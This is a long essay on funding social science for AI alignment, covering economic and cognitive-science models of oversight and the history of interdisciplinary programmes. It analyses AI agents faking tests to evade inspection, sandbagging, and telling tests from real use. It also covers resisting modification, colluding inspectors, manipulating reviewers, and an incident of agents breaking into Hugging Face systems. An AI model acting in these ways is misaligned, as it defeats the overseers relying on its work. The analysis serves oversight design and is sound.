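A White House spokesman told Riddle that the administration was committed to American dominance in advanced technologies, "not in ideologically driven social sciences". Aron Culotta, a computer scientist at Tulane University, took the opposite view. He told her that almost everything that can go wrong with AI does so where people and AI meet, citing people's growing attachment to chatbots and their trust in what the systems produce. His claim is too strong for alignment researchers, who worry about models that would misbehave whoever was using them. But it fits his examples, and understanding those would help the White House pursue its own AI priorities.

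Finkelstein, a doctoral student in social psychology, takes a more favourable view of the administration's plans in *FY27 Science Budget* (2026), arguing that warnings about the end of American science present only one side of a policy debate. She says the administration wants to concentrate research money on a few priorities, with AI and other emerging technologies among the first, and that Congress has consistently rejected the most severe cuts. This is a fair point about the overall science budget, but it is less reassuring about SBE. NSF announced the closure three months after Congress had told it to protect the directorate's budget, and a programme with no open calls or reviewers can stop working even if the law still funds it.

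Scientific societies, including FABBS, and two college instructors sued NSF in Massachusetts in autumn 2026. Higher Ed Dive's *Researchers and faculty sue NSF over axing of its social science unit* describes their argument. They say the statutes governing NSF direct it to support the social sciences, and that it could not lawfully close the unit, its main means of doing so, without a director, without consulting the board that Congress created for such decisions, and without giving reasons. NSF has had no permanent director since Panchanathan resigned in April 2025, and President Trump had dismissed every member of the board. The plaintiffs listed research on the use and effects of AI among the work that would never start. They have asked the court to block the closure, but even if they won quickly, NSF would have to bring back the staff it had reassigned and the university scientists it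 had sent home.

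## What can economists and cognitive scientists add to alignment?

AISI's systemic safety grants let applicants choose any problem in society's use of AI. For the Alignment Project, AISI and its partners instead set the problem themselves, AI systems that act against people's intentions, and asked researchers from any discipline what they could do about it. Economists have long studied how to get good work out of people whose motives are hidden. Cognitive scientists know how people misjudge things, which matters because developers train AI models partly on human judgements.

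### One problem, sorted by discipline

The project opened on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the project's first backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, UKRI, Anthropic, several philanthropic funders and Amazon Web Services, which offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. OpenAI, Microsoft and Australia's AI safety institute had joined by February 2026, when the total reached £27 million.

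Public, company and charitable money therefore paid for the same programme, and some of the companies build the models being studied. OpenAI said its money would not influence which projects were selected, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The rules alone did not guarantee this, since UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder to score applications by its own criteria.

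The AI Security Institute (AISI) turned its two research goals, preventing dangerous actions by AI systems and designing systems that don't attempt them, into lists of questions for each discipline. It suggested that readers go straight to their own field, so an economist didn't have to work out how economics related to AI. AISI's launch post for alignment researchers, *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, said the lists deliberately favoured areas the AI safety community "currently underrates". AISI welcomed people who had never thought about alignment and accepted non-technical proposals that met its priorities.

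The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Each shortlisted team spent several weeks improving its proposal with an AISI researcher, who took no part in the final decision. The collaboration probably helped newcomers most, because an economist with a good theorem may not know which alignment problem it solves.

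Most of the awards that funders and universities have described involve mathematics. The economists Alex Smolin and Piotr Dworczak received one for work on misalignment and trust (Toulouse School of Economics, *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!*, 2026). At Stanford, the statistician John Duchi leads a project on what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences (Stanford MS&E, *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*). Canada funded four projects at $165,000 each for a year (Brooks, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, 2026). One uses game theory to seek guarantees about groups of AI agents, two use statistics, and the fourth uses simulated physics data to study how models learn.

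One of the Canadian statistics projects shows that a field can contribute without studying people. Bei Jiang, at the University of Alberta, wants to estimate the probability of failures too rare for ordinary testing to find. If a model fails once in 100,000 uses, 1,000 tests have only about a 1% chance of revealing the fault. Statisticians already have tools for rare events, but Brooks reports that people who evaluate language models seldom use them.

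UK AISI said in February 2026 that applications for another round would open that summer. By August, *The Alignment Project* on its website described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although AISI expected to run other academic grants. The page gave no reason. An economist who had used a first award to enter the field could not count on a second round of the same kind.

### How often must someone check?

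UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* treats alignment as a game between a principal, who wants something done, and an AI agent that does it. The agent may know more than the principal and may have different goals. Economists have studied this relationship for decades between employers and workers, insurers and drivers, and shareholders and managers. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that mechanism design, the economics of setting rules for self-interested participants, already covers ideas that AI researchers have recently renamed. One example is "deferred subversion", in which an agent waits for a better moment to act against its principal.

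The economist Gary Becker modelled a criminal as someone who weighs the gain from a crime against the chance and consequences of getting caught. *Alignment as Equilibrium Design* starts from this model and treats alignment as a problem of incentives and correction, leaving aside the question of what human values are.

Suppose an AI agent writes software for a hospital and can take a shortcut by faking the results of its tests. It gains 1 if nobody notices and loses 9 if somebody catches it. If the hospital checks a proportion *p* of the agent's work at random, the shortcut is worth on average

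(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 9 = 1 − 10*p*.

This is zero when *p* is 10%. If the hospital checks more than that, the agent does better by running the tests. In general, for a gain *g* and a loss *L*, the proportion checked has to be at least *g*/(*g* + *L*). Raising the loss from 9 to 99 would cut the necessary checking to 1%, which was Becker's point about fines, that a severe penalty can replace a lot of policing.

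The same arithmetic applies even if the agent doesn't weigh gains against penalties as a burglar might. Reinforcement learning is a training method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a higher score, and the scores could be 1 for faking tests undetected and −9 for getting caught. Checking 5% of the work would then train the agent to fake tests, because faking would earn 0.5 on average and honest work would earn 0. Checking 15% would lower the average for faking to −0.5 and train the agent not to do it.

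But the 10% figure holds only under several assumptions, and changing any of them changes the answer.

| Change to the example | Proportion of work to check |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| The inspector spots half of the faked tests | 20% |
| The inspector spots one in twelve | Checking everything is not enough |
| An unnoticed shortcut gains 100 instead of 1 | About 92% |
| The agent can tell which work the hospital will check | No proportion works |
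| The inspector is another AI that covers for the agent | No proportion works |

It is also unclear what the loss consists of. During training it is just a lower score. After deployment, the hospital can't fine or imprison the agent, but it can restrict, retrain or replace it. Those measures deter only an agent whose aims they would frustrate, and such an agent also has a reason to hide its aims. UK AISI asks how this would affect safety methods, since an agent that knows it is in training may try to avoid being modified.

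Gabriel Carroll's *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (2015) shows that a principal who doesn't know everything an agent could do gets the best guarantee by paying the agent a fixed share of the proceeds. Suppose the agent gets half, and one action known to the principal earns 100 and costs the agent 20 in effort. The agent would make 30 from that action, so it will choose another only if that gives it at least 30. Half the proceeds must then be at least 30, so the principal, who gets the other half, also gets at least 30 whatever the agent chooses.

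UK AISI points out that this result assumes no action can severely harm the principal. Suppose another action costs the agent nothing, and earns 200 nine times out of ten but loses 10,000 the tenth time. If the agent doesn't share losses, it makes 90 on average and prefers this gamble, while the principal loses 910 on average. AISI asked economists to find the best rule when the principal must give up some usefulness to lower the chance of such harm. This is a well-defined problem in economic theory, and a machine-learning team might not have known that most of the solution already existed.

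### Testing an agent that forgets

The award to economists that the AI Security Institute (AISI) described in most detail went to Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues. According to AISI, they are studying how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time, and what they call memory design. Developers can choose what an AI system remembers, which may let them influence its behaviour in ways that wouldn't work on people.

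*Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*, a 2024 paper by Chen and colleagues, models a principal who can neither limit what an agent does nor punish it, and so can't use Becker's method. The principal can run tests that resemble the real task, and the agent doesn't know whether it is facing a test or the real task.

Suppose a developer runs nine tests before one real task, makes all ten look alike and erases the agent's memory after each. A misaligned agent that always misbehaves will fail the first test, and the developer will never use it. One that always behaves will reach the real task but gain nothing from it. If the agent can only choose one probability of misbehaving for all ten occasions, its best choice is one in ten. It then has a 61% chance of being exposed by a test and a 39% chance of passing all nine. If it passes, it has a 10% chance of misbehaving on the real task, so the developer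 suffers harm about 4% of the time. The uncertainty makes a misaligned agent either behave better or give itself away, the two effects the paper examines.

If the agent recognises the tests, it will pass all nine and misbehave on the tenth task every time. The economic analysis therefore shows that a model's ability to tell a test from real use matters most, but people who study models need to find out whether a particular model has that ability.

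### When nobody knows how aligned the agent is

In September 2026, Bergemann and Morris published *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* with Andrew Koh. Its subject is close to the award's, but that doesn't show that the grant funded it. *What Transactive Energy Already Knows*, an economics commentary from Knowledge Problem, describes the question as how to govern an agent whose abilities and goals can't be fully observed. It compares this with a recent incident in which AI agents coordinated undetected and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

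One application in the paper concerns sandbagging, in which a model hides some of its ability. The designer doesn't know how many actions the model can take or how far its goals differ from hers. Bergemann, Koh and Morris show that if more capable models are also less biased, she can do as well as if she knew both. This is probably because she would want to give more capable models more freedom, so a capable model gains nothing by pretending to be weak, and a weak one can't demonstrate abilities it doesn't have.

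If more capable models were also more biased, they would have a reason to hide their capability, because the designer would want to restrict them. Whether real models fit this pattern is an empirical question. More capable models may understand instructions better, but they may also be better at pursuing goals of their own.

The same paper treats alignment and control as a joint problem, because the value of one depends on how much the designer has of the other. A simple example shows why this matters to a funder. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a model is aligned. Letting it act freely gains 10 if it is aligned and loses 50 if it isn't, while restricting it gains 2 either way. Free use is worth −2 on average, so the designer restricts the model and gets 2. With a perfect test of alignment, she could let the model act freely if it is aligned and restrict it if it isn't. That is worth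 8.4 on average, so the test adds 6.4.

Now suppose that better control methods raise the value of a restricted model from 2 to 7. She gets 7 without the test and 9.4 with it, so the test adds only 2.4. Research on control has cut the value of research on testing by more than half. A panel that scores each proposal separately, as most grant panels do, can't take this effect into account.

Bergemann, Koh and Morris also consider several agents at once, each with beliefs about the others' abilities, goals and beliefs. They apply this to agents that report on one another and to using a weaker AI to discipline a stronger one. Their examples are stylised, and a developer would still need experiments to test whether language models respond to such rules as the theory predicts.

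In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) study a designer who lets an AI of unknown alignment choose whom to treat. She can limit the proportion of people it treats and the information it sees. They find that a cautious designer should first delegate the cases with the most uncertain outcomes, and add more certain ones only as she accepts more risk. In a hospital, that would mean letting the AI decide about patients for whom a drug is about as likely to work as not. An honest AI helps most in these cases, and a hostile one probably does less damage than if it could withhold a drug that nearly always works.

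Their less intuitive result is that the designer should sometimes let the AI see information that predicts a treatment will succeed but restrict information that predicts harm. Without the restricted information, the AI can't single out the patients a drug would injure. A hospital would normally want its system to know about allergies, so a designer who followed this advice would need another safeguard for those patients.

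### What will the agent choose to reveal?

Reviewers usually depend on an agent's own account of its work. Information design, another branch of economics, studies what a better-informed party will reveal when it wants to influence someone's decision. UK AISI asks applicants to apply it to AI systems that may be trying to manipulate the people who supervise them.

A 2011 result by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow shows that a reviewer can understand exactly how an agent chooses its recommendations and still gain nothing from them. Suppose an agent proposes 100 changes to a hospital's software, of which 30 are good and 70 are harmful, and a reviewer approves any change that is at least 50% likely to be good. The agent wants as many approvals as possible. If it described every change accurately, she would approve 30. Instead it recommends all the good ones and 30 of the harmful ones. She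 knows this, so she knows each recommended change is 50% likely to be good, and she approves all 60. At 50% she is indifferent between approving and rejecting, so she is no better off than if she had rejected everything.

The reviewer can do better by committing to approve only changes that are at least 80% likely to be good. The agent can then include no more than seven harmful changes alongside the 30 good ones. But she has to keep to this rule even when she is busy and a change is 60% likely to be good.

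Another approach, suggested by UK AISI, is to restrict the form of the agent's messages. The reviewer might accept only test results that the agent can't alter. If she knows a test exists and the agent doesn't show her the result, she can assume it was bad. Economists have understood this since the early 1980s, when Paul Milgrom and others analysed how sellers disclose the quality of their goods. The method fails if she doesn't know which tests the agent could have run, as is likely when the agent is the expert.

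All of these models assume that both sides calculate well. AISI asked how the results would change if they don't, a question for both economists and cognitive scientists.

### Why more judges can make things worse

Training on human ratings makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers people prefer. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* lists reasons these ratings may be wrong, including limited attention, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots. It focuses on cases where the model knows more than the raters and where an answer's quality is a matter of fact that someone could in theory establish.

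Random errors cancel out when enough people give ratings, but systematic errors, which push most people the same way, do not. Suppose a patient asks a medical chatbot whether her home remedy will work, and the model produces a correct answer and a flattering wrong one. If each judge independently prefers the flattering answer with probability 0.6, a company that hired more judges would become more certain of the wrong answer. A majority of 11 judges would choose it about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

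The Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about majority votes in 1785. If each of 101 judges prefers the wrong answer with probability 0.4, the majority will choose the right one about 98% of the time. But if each judge is more likely to be wrong than right, adding judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The theorem also assumes that the judges err independently. If all 101 have read the same misleading article, asking them may be little better than asking one.

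Cognitive scientists have several ideas for getting the right answer from such a group. One that UK AISI lists is to give more weight to confident judges. If the judges who see through the flattery were more confident than the others, and the company counted each of their votes twice, the 101 judges would choose the right answer about 92% of the time. If the flattered judges were more confident, the weighting would make the result even worse, so a company would have to measure who is confident about what before weighting the votes.

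*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes another method, which asks each judge to predict what the others will choose. People who recognise flattery know that it fools others, while the people it fools often don't suspect that anyone disagrees. If the judges predict on average that 75% will choose the flattering answer and only 60% do, the correct answer is more popular than expected, so the method selects it. This works only if those who know the truth also know that they are in a minority.

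UK AISI also asked whether raters should discuss their choices first, how long they should think, and whether they follow AI assistants too readily or ignore them. Psychologists know how to run these experiments. Computer scientists could run them too, but might not know that discussion can greatly improve a group's accuracy, or that people use their time poorly when choosing.

Researchers disagree about whether people's judgements have a right answer. In their 2026 workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues describe human values as hidden, dependent on context and changing, and ask how alignment should deal with AI systems that themselves change people's values. Two of the five organisers work at AISI, so the institute evidently knows that its list covers only part of the problem. The 101 judges can be wrong about whether a remedy works,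 but it takes a philosophical argument to call the majority's preference an error when they are judging whether a patient should choose a longer life or an easier one.

Human limits also affect the inspection example. UK AISI points out that someone auditing an AI agent's work may see almost nothing but acceptable work, which makes it hard to stay alert for the rare failure. Psychologists had measured this in other settings. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage scans. People missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only one in a hundred did.

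An inspector who misses 30% of faked tests would have to check about 14% of the agent's work instead of 10%. If inspections deterred faking, faked tests would also become rarer, and the inspector would get worse at spotting them. A hospital could plant faked tests to keep its inspectors alert, much as airports insert images of weapons into baggage scans. An economist working alone would probably have assumed that the inspector's skill was constant.

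### Experiments with human judges

The case for these experiments predates the Alignment Project. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then both at OpenAI, published *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* in 2019. Irving and other colleagues had already proposed training AI systems through debate, in which two copies of a model argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. The method depends on lies being easier to expose than to defend, and on judges noticing when a lie is exposed. Because models at the time could not hold such a debate, Irving and Askell proposed that people play every part, with experts debating and non-experts judging, so that researchers could learn how judges go wrong before anyone had trained a debating model. Irving is now chief scientist at UK AISI, which credits the 2019 paper with inspiring its questions on human error.

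OpenAI ran trials of this kind, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. According to UK AISI, they exposed flaws in the debate rules. Dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language, or by making long arguments with a flaw that was hard to find. Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed a form of cross-examination to deal with the ambiguity. A debater could establish what its opponent had meant by a claim by questioning a copy of the opponent from the time it made the claim, and the judge would see the answers. This remedy is difficult to test with human debaters, because nobody can restore a person's earlier state of mind.

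Later trials used reading comprehension. Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people read long passages and write arguments for both right and wrong answers in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. Other people who had not read the full passage then tried to choose the right answer. The arguments did not make them more accurate, but short extracts from the passage did.

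In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), debaters answered each other over several rounds and quoted from a text that the judge could not otherwise see. Judges were right in 84% of the debates, compared with 74% of sessions with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The result probably differs from the 2022 one because the debaters could rebut each other, though the studies differed in other ways too.

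Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges reached 88% accuracy after reading debates, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the possible answers. Debate worked better when the models were more persuasive, which is encouraging for a method meant to supervise stronger systems.

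In each of these experiments, the debaters had read a text that the judges didn't have. This makes the right answer easy to score, but alignment researchers worry about a different problem. A nurse who reviews an AI system's dosing software may have every line of it and still be unable to follow it, so quoting the relevant line wouldn't help her the way it helped the judges.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) came closer to testing systematic error. Its judges, some with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and others sceptical, assessed claims about the disease after talking either to one AI adviser or to two who argued opposite sides. Compared with a single adviser, debate raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points overall, but by about 15 among the mainstream judges and only about 5 among the sceptics. Debate therefore gave the least help to the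 judges who were most inclined to be wrong, and whose shared errors would do the most damage in training.

Other studies looked at what people reward. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also ran experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Participants who got flattering responses became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated the responses as better and trusted the model more. This is good evidence that the error in the example of the 101 judges is real and runs in that direction, though it doesn't establish a probability of 0.6.

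Training on such ratings can make a model's answers harder to judge. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to check a model's answers from before and after training on human approval. The training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. People accepted wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often on reading questions and 18 points more often on programming problems.

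An AI assistant can help human checkers, depending on what it shows them. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied people checking facts in AI-generated text. People who saw the assistant's verdict, explanation and confidence relied on it too much, while those who saw only the evidence it had found relied on it more appropriately. A company could apply this result directly by changing what its raters see.

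### Which findings changed how companies train or test models?

Flattery is the clearest case of a change, though public complaints probably contributed more to it than experiments did. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it had made the model excessively agreeable. OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. Trials with users had looked favourable, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly wrong. This closely resembles the example of the 101 judges, because a very large number of ratings favoured the worse model.

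OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch. Anthropic researchers had shown in 2023, before the update, that people sometimes prefer convincing flattery to correct answers. The new tests address this known bias, but they would not catch a bias in the ratings that nobody has looked for, such as a preference for answers that sound like a doctor's.

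The debate experiments have mostly influenced other research. The flaws that Barnes found led to the proposal for cross-examination and later to prover-estimator debate, a protocol designed to limit the advantage of arguments with hidden flaws. Michael and colleagues did not use cross-examination, and nobody had tested prover-estimator debate on people when AISI wrote its research agenda. No developer appears to have announced that it trains a released model through debate with human judges.

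Voudouris and colleagues conclude that cognitive science has had a limited role in how companies develop the most advanced models. They add that researchers have rarely applied what psychologists know about biased judgement to the rating of open-ended text, such as chatbots produce. Limited access to large models is probably part of the reason. A psychologist can recruit 101 judges for a few hundred pounds, but only a company that trains large models can test whether correcting the judges' ratings produces a better model. AISI offered computing credits and, for some projects, advice from its own researchers, which is enough for experiments on small models. A company would still have to choose to repeat the successful experiments on its own models.

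## What is known about funding several disciplines together?

Governments funded several disciplines together long before they worried about AI safety. The longest record comes from genetics, with others from nanotechnology, synthetic biology and the European Union's research programmes. Most of the evidence is historical or autobiographical, with a few statistical studies. Nobody appears to have compared matched programmes with and without a mix of disciplines, so the evidence can show that features of a programme are associated with joint work, but not that they caused it.

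### The Human Genome Project's fixed share

The Human Genome Project mapped human DNA between 1990 and 2003. In October 1988 James Watson, the project's first director at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced that part of the project's budget would pay for studies of its effects on society. This became the Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) programme.

*Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) traces the funding of this research, known as ELSI, from the start of the Human Genome Project. NIH's genome centre first set aside 3% of its budget for ELSI and reached 5% in 1991. The Department of Energy, the project's other American funder, set aside 3% after Senator Al Gore challenged one of its officials at a hearing. In 1993 Congress made 5% the legal minimum for the NIH centre. The centre has stayed close to that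 minimum, spending between 5.1% and 5.4% on ELSI in every year from 2018 to 2021. But its total budget grew, so ELSI money rose from $1.57 million in 1990 to about $22 million in 2020.

The programme created a field of research. According to Dolan and colleagues, policymakers previously had virtually no literature to use on the social effects of a new technology. The programme's researchers have since written thousands of articles and books, and have developed better consent forms for genetic studies and rules for sharing genomic data. Dolan and colleagues also credit the research with contributing to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 and to the evidence behind the Supreme Court's ruling against the gene patents of the company Myriad Genetics. They work in the field themselves, and one of their institutions is a centre that the programme funds. Many other people campaigned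 for the same changes, so it is hard to say how much the research added.

The effect on health insurance is easier to trace. An ELSI task force sent its recommendations to the White House in 1992, and the Clinton administration included them in its health bill. That bill failed, but a 1996 law stopped insurers from treating a genetic prediction of disease as a pre-existing condition in someone who was not ill.

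Critics said the programme ran alongside the science without changing it. According to *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that ELSI researchers studied the consequences of genetics too much and steered the research itself too little. He also thought they couldn't be independent critics from inside the project. Watson may not have intended the programme to change the science. Lori Andrews, a law professor who chaired its working group, reported him as saying he wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". She had fallen out with the programme by the time she published this, but his remark that "It kept us from being attacked", quoted in *Grand Challenges in Global Health*, supports her account.

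Andrews resigned in February 1996. Francis Collins, Watson's successor, had vetoed the group's plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics, and she accused his centre of interfering in the group's budget and public positions. Her temporary replacement, the sociologist Troy Duster, asked why the money was split 95 to 5 and not 50 to 50. An outside review that December concluded that the group's mandate was too broad for any single body, and the remaining members resigned. The committees that followed mostly analysed the grants and suggested priorities. Dolan and colleagues leave open whether Collins meant to curb the group. They note that other government committees took over much of its policy work, though few of those were truly independent of NIH.

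A reserved budget also didn't guarantee a mix of disciplines. By 2000 the NIH centre had spent more than $58 million on the programme, but a planning group that reviewed the grants that year found very few legal, philosophical, sociological or economic analyses. The group suggested that NIH's standard research grant might be the reason.

Some genome scientists doubted that studying the project's consequences was a good use of its money. Some bioethicists feared that the money would draw scholars away from more pressing problems in medicine and make them reluctant to criticise the project that paid them.

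### Social scientists inside the laboratory

US policymakers tried to fix the separation in nanotechnology by putting social scientists in research facilities. In 2003 Congress required federally funded nanotechnology research to integrate work on societal, ethical and environmental concerns "insofar as possible", but did not explain how. Ana Viseu took one of the resulting jobs, at the Cornell NanoScale Facility. The facility lets visiting researchers use its equipment and led a national network of twelve sites.

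In *Caring for nanotechnology?*, Viseu (2015) describes her three years at a nanotechnology facility, where she wanted to study how people worked and develop new ways of working with them. At her interview, the director asked her to name the social and ethical implications of nanotechnology, as if she could list them in advance. Staff introduced her as the "ethics coordinator", though she was not an ethicist. After she spent three nights in the cleanroom learning to make nanoscale devices, her colleagues became warmer. The director was also pleased, and planned to report her visit in the facility's annual review as public outreach.

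Viseu made her most useful suggestion when the staff were planning training videos for people who used the machines. She proposed asking those people what they found difficult. After an awkward silence, the manager said they could perhaps talk to the users who were "accommodating". That would leave out the users who were having trouble, who were the reason for making the videos.

The facility had about 30 full-time staff. Its director told Viseu that about 95% of the budget went on infrastructure, which was why there was "only one of you and not 5 of you". Viseu concluded that this kind of integration was designed to fail, because the scientists wanted a social scientist who would observe without disturbing anything.

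Her account covers one facility and is based on her own notes, and the director would probably describe the place differently. But other researchers, mostly women, told her similar stories when she spoke about it at conferences. She also says that embedded social scientists seldom publish their failures. If so, the published accounts give too favourable a picture, even though most of them are already ambivalent.

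One published example of failure comes from synthetic biology, the engineering of living organisms. Paul Rabinow and Gaymon Bennett joined an NSF-funded research centre hoping to work with its biologists as equals. Viseu reports that they were the only participants who depended entirely on the centre's money, and that the collaboration ended with Rabinow's dismissal.

British social scientists had a similar problem with the roles others expected them to play. In *Taking roles in interdisciplinary collaborations*, Balmer, Calvert, Marris and colleagues (2015) pooled their experiences in synthetic biology and described roles that they had chosen, that others had assumed they would take, or that colleagues had "foisted upon" them. A year later, in *Five Rules of Thumb for Post-ELSI Interdisciplinary Collaborations* (2016), the same group drew on more than 48 years of combined experience of such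 work. They recommended experimenting together, taking risks, reflecting jointly on the collaboration, discussing goals that the partners don't share, and being good neighbours. Nobody has tested these rules against an alternative.

Discussing unshared goals is probably the hardest of these to reconcile with a grant competition. An engineer may want nurses to accept a chatbot while a sociologist wants to know whether the ward should have one at all. A team applying for money has a strong incentive to hide such differences. A funder could ask each partner to state separately what would count as success.

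### Counting partners in Europe

The European Union adopted its own version of ELSI in 1994 and later required the social sciences and humanities across its research programmes. The European Commission flags the research topics where it thinks these disciplines matter most, then counts how many projects include them.

By the European Commission's counts, the social sciences and humanities look well represented in Horizon Europe, the EU research programme for 2021 to 2027. ERA Portal Austria's *New report looks at SSH integration* (2025) summarises the Commission's report on the programme's first three years. In the part that funds collaborative research on social and industrial problems, the Commission flagged about 40% of topics as relevant to these fields. Those topics received €7.2 billion, or 41% of the budget, compared with 33% in the previous programme, Horizon 2020. Among projects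 on flagged topics, 88% had at least one partner from these fields, and 22% of all partners came from them.

A project partner may do very little of the research. According to the Research Council of Finland's *Social sciences and humanities played an important role*, the European Commission counted an organisation as a social sciences and humanities partner in Horizon 2020 if at least 66% of its experts on the project came from those disciplines. Three sociologists who wrote one chapter at the end would have counted under this rule, while a hospital team of two engineers and a sociologist who worked together every day would not. Science Business, a news service on research policy, concluded from the Horizon Europe report that policymakers still had no clear picture of what such partners contribute.

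The European Alliance for Social Sciences and Humanities, which lobbies for these disciplines, instead measured the share of funded researchers' articles that appeared in social science or humanities journals. The table gives results from its *SSH integration* (2025) for the areas that match most closely between the two programmes.

| Research area | Horizon 2020 | Horizon Europe, to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
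| Health | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Food | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Security | 13.0% | 6.7% |
| Society | 75.6% | 58.9% |
| Average, all areas | 7.1% | 7.5% |

Funding for flagged topics had grown considerably, but the average share of publications had barely changed. EASSH concluded that the Commission greatly overestimates integration, and that flagging a topic is not evidence of it. The criticism is fair, though EASSH has an interest in finding a shortfall.

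EASSH's own measure is seriously flawed as a test of joint work because it classifies articles by journal. An article that a sociologist and a surgeon write together for a medical journal does not count as social science, while one that the sociologist publishes alone in a sociology journal counts in full, even if the two never speak. EASSH defends the method by citing evidence that people on mixed projects tend to publish in their own field's journals, but people who work separately would do the same.

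### Do mixed proposals and papers fare worse?

Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, studied all 18,476 proposals to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme from 2010 to 2014. Most earlier studies had covered only funded proposals or small samples. The programme funds basic research in every academic field, so interdisciplinary proposals compete directly with narrower ones.

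Applicants had to describe each proposal with one or more of 1,238 field codes and give each code a percentage. The codes form a hierarchy, in which phylogeny (the study of evolutionary descent) falls under evolutionary biology, which falls under biology. Bromham and colleagues scored each proposal with a formula that ecologists use to measure species diversity. A proposal with one code scores 0. The score rises towards 1 as the fields get further apart in the hierarchy and their shares become more equal, so a proposal combining biology and art scores higher than one combining biochemistry and genetics.

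The fitted chance of funding fell steadily as the score rose, from about 20% for a proposal in a single field to about 17% halfway up the scale and about 15% at the top. The pattern held after controlling for the year, the main field, the number of investigators and the type of university, and it appeared in nearly all fields. Proposals with more investigators did slightly better, but team size was almost unrelated to the mix of fields.

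Bromham and colleagues couldn't tell whether reviewers were biased against interdisciplinary proposals or the proposals were worse, because the study had no independent measure of quality. Reviewers from one field may not understand the parts of a proposal outside it, and a new combination of fields takes more explaining. But a team still learning to work together may also write a less focused plan. Gabriele Bammer, commenting on the result in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?*, favours the first explanation and argues that reviewers trained in one discipline may be ill-equipped to judge how a team plans to combine several.

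This penalty matters most in an open competition. UKRI avoided some of it in its keystone call by excluding narrow teams, so that mixed bids competed only with each other. Reviewers still had to understand bids that combined several disciplines.

Citation studies disagree on whether interdisciplinary research has more influence once funded. Bromham and colleagues describe the results as mixed, with some studies finding greater long-term impact and others not. Part of the disagreement is probably about what to measure. One study they cite finds different effects for combinations of neighbouring fields and combinations of distant ones. Another finds distinct effects for the number of fields, the balance between them and the distance between them. Citations are also a poor guide for a funder who wants a safer hospital, since a checklist that every ward uses may never be cited in a journal.

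### Who works with whom on AI

AI safety and AI ethics both study harm from AI, but they developed largely separately. Safety researchers have concentrated on controlling powerful systems and preventing catastrophe, while ethics researchers study bias, accountability and the effects of systems already in use. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how separate the two fields are by looking at who writes papers with whom.

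One study used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers about safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. It classed papers that matched only safety keywords as "pure" safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as "pure" ethics, and the 609 that matched both as mixed. It then labelled authors in the same way, based on their papers. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorships were between people in the same camp. Random pairing would give about half, because the camps are similar in size.

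Roytburg and Miller's result is probably good evidence of a real divide, but the figure exaggerates it. If two researchers write two papers together about deceptive models, those papers make them co-authors and also label both as safety researchers, so their tie is bound to count as one within a camp. A pure safety author can't have written with a pure ethics author, because their joint paper would have to be both. Every tie across camps must therefore involve someone with a mixed record whom Roytburg and Miller assigned to one side. Under their own labels, 51% of the authors with two or more papers were mixed, which is hard to reconcile with two completely separate communities. They checked the result by shuffling the labels at random, but shuffling also removes the built-in similarity between co-authors, so the real network looks more divided by comparison. A better test would label each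 author using only the papers written without the co-author in question.

Roytburg and Miller also report that the connections between the camps depend on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors that link a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. When they randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 52.9%. When they removed the 100 best-connected authors, that share fell to zero in both the real and the randomized networks. AI research as a whole relies on a few prolific collaborators, and the divide between safety and ethics adds only a little to this.

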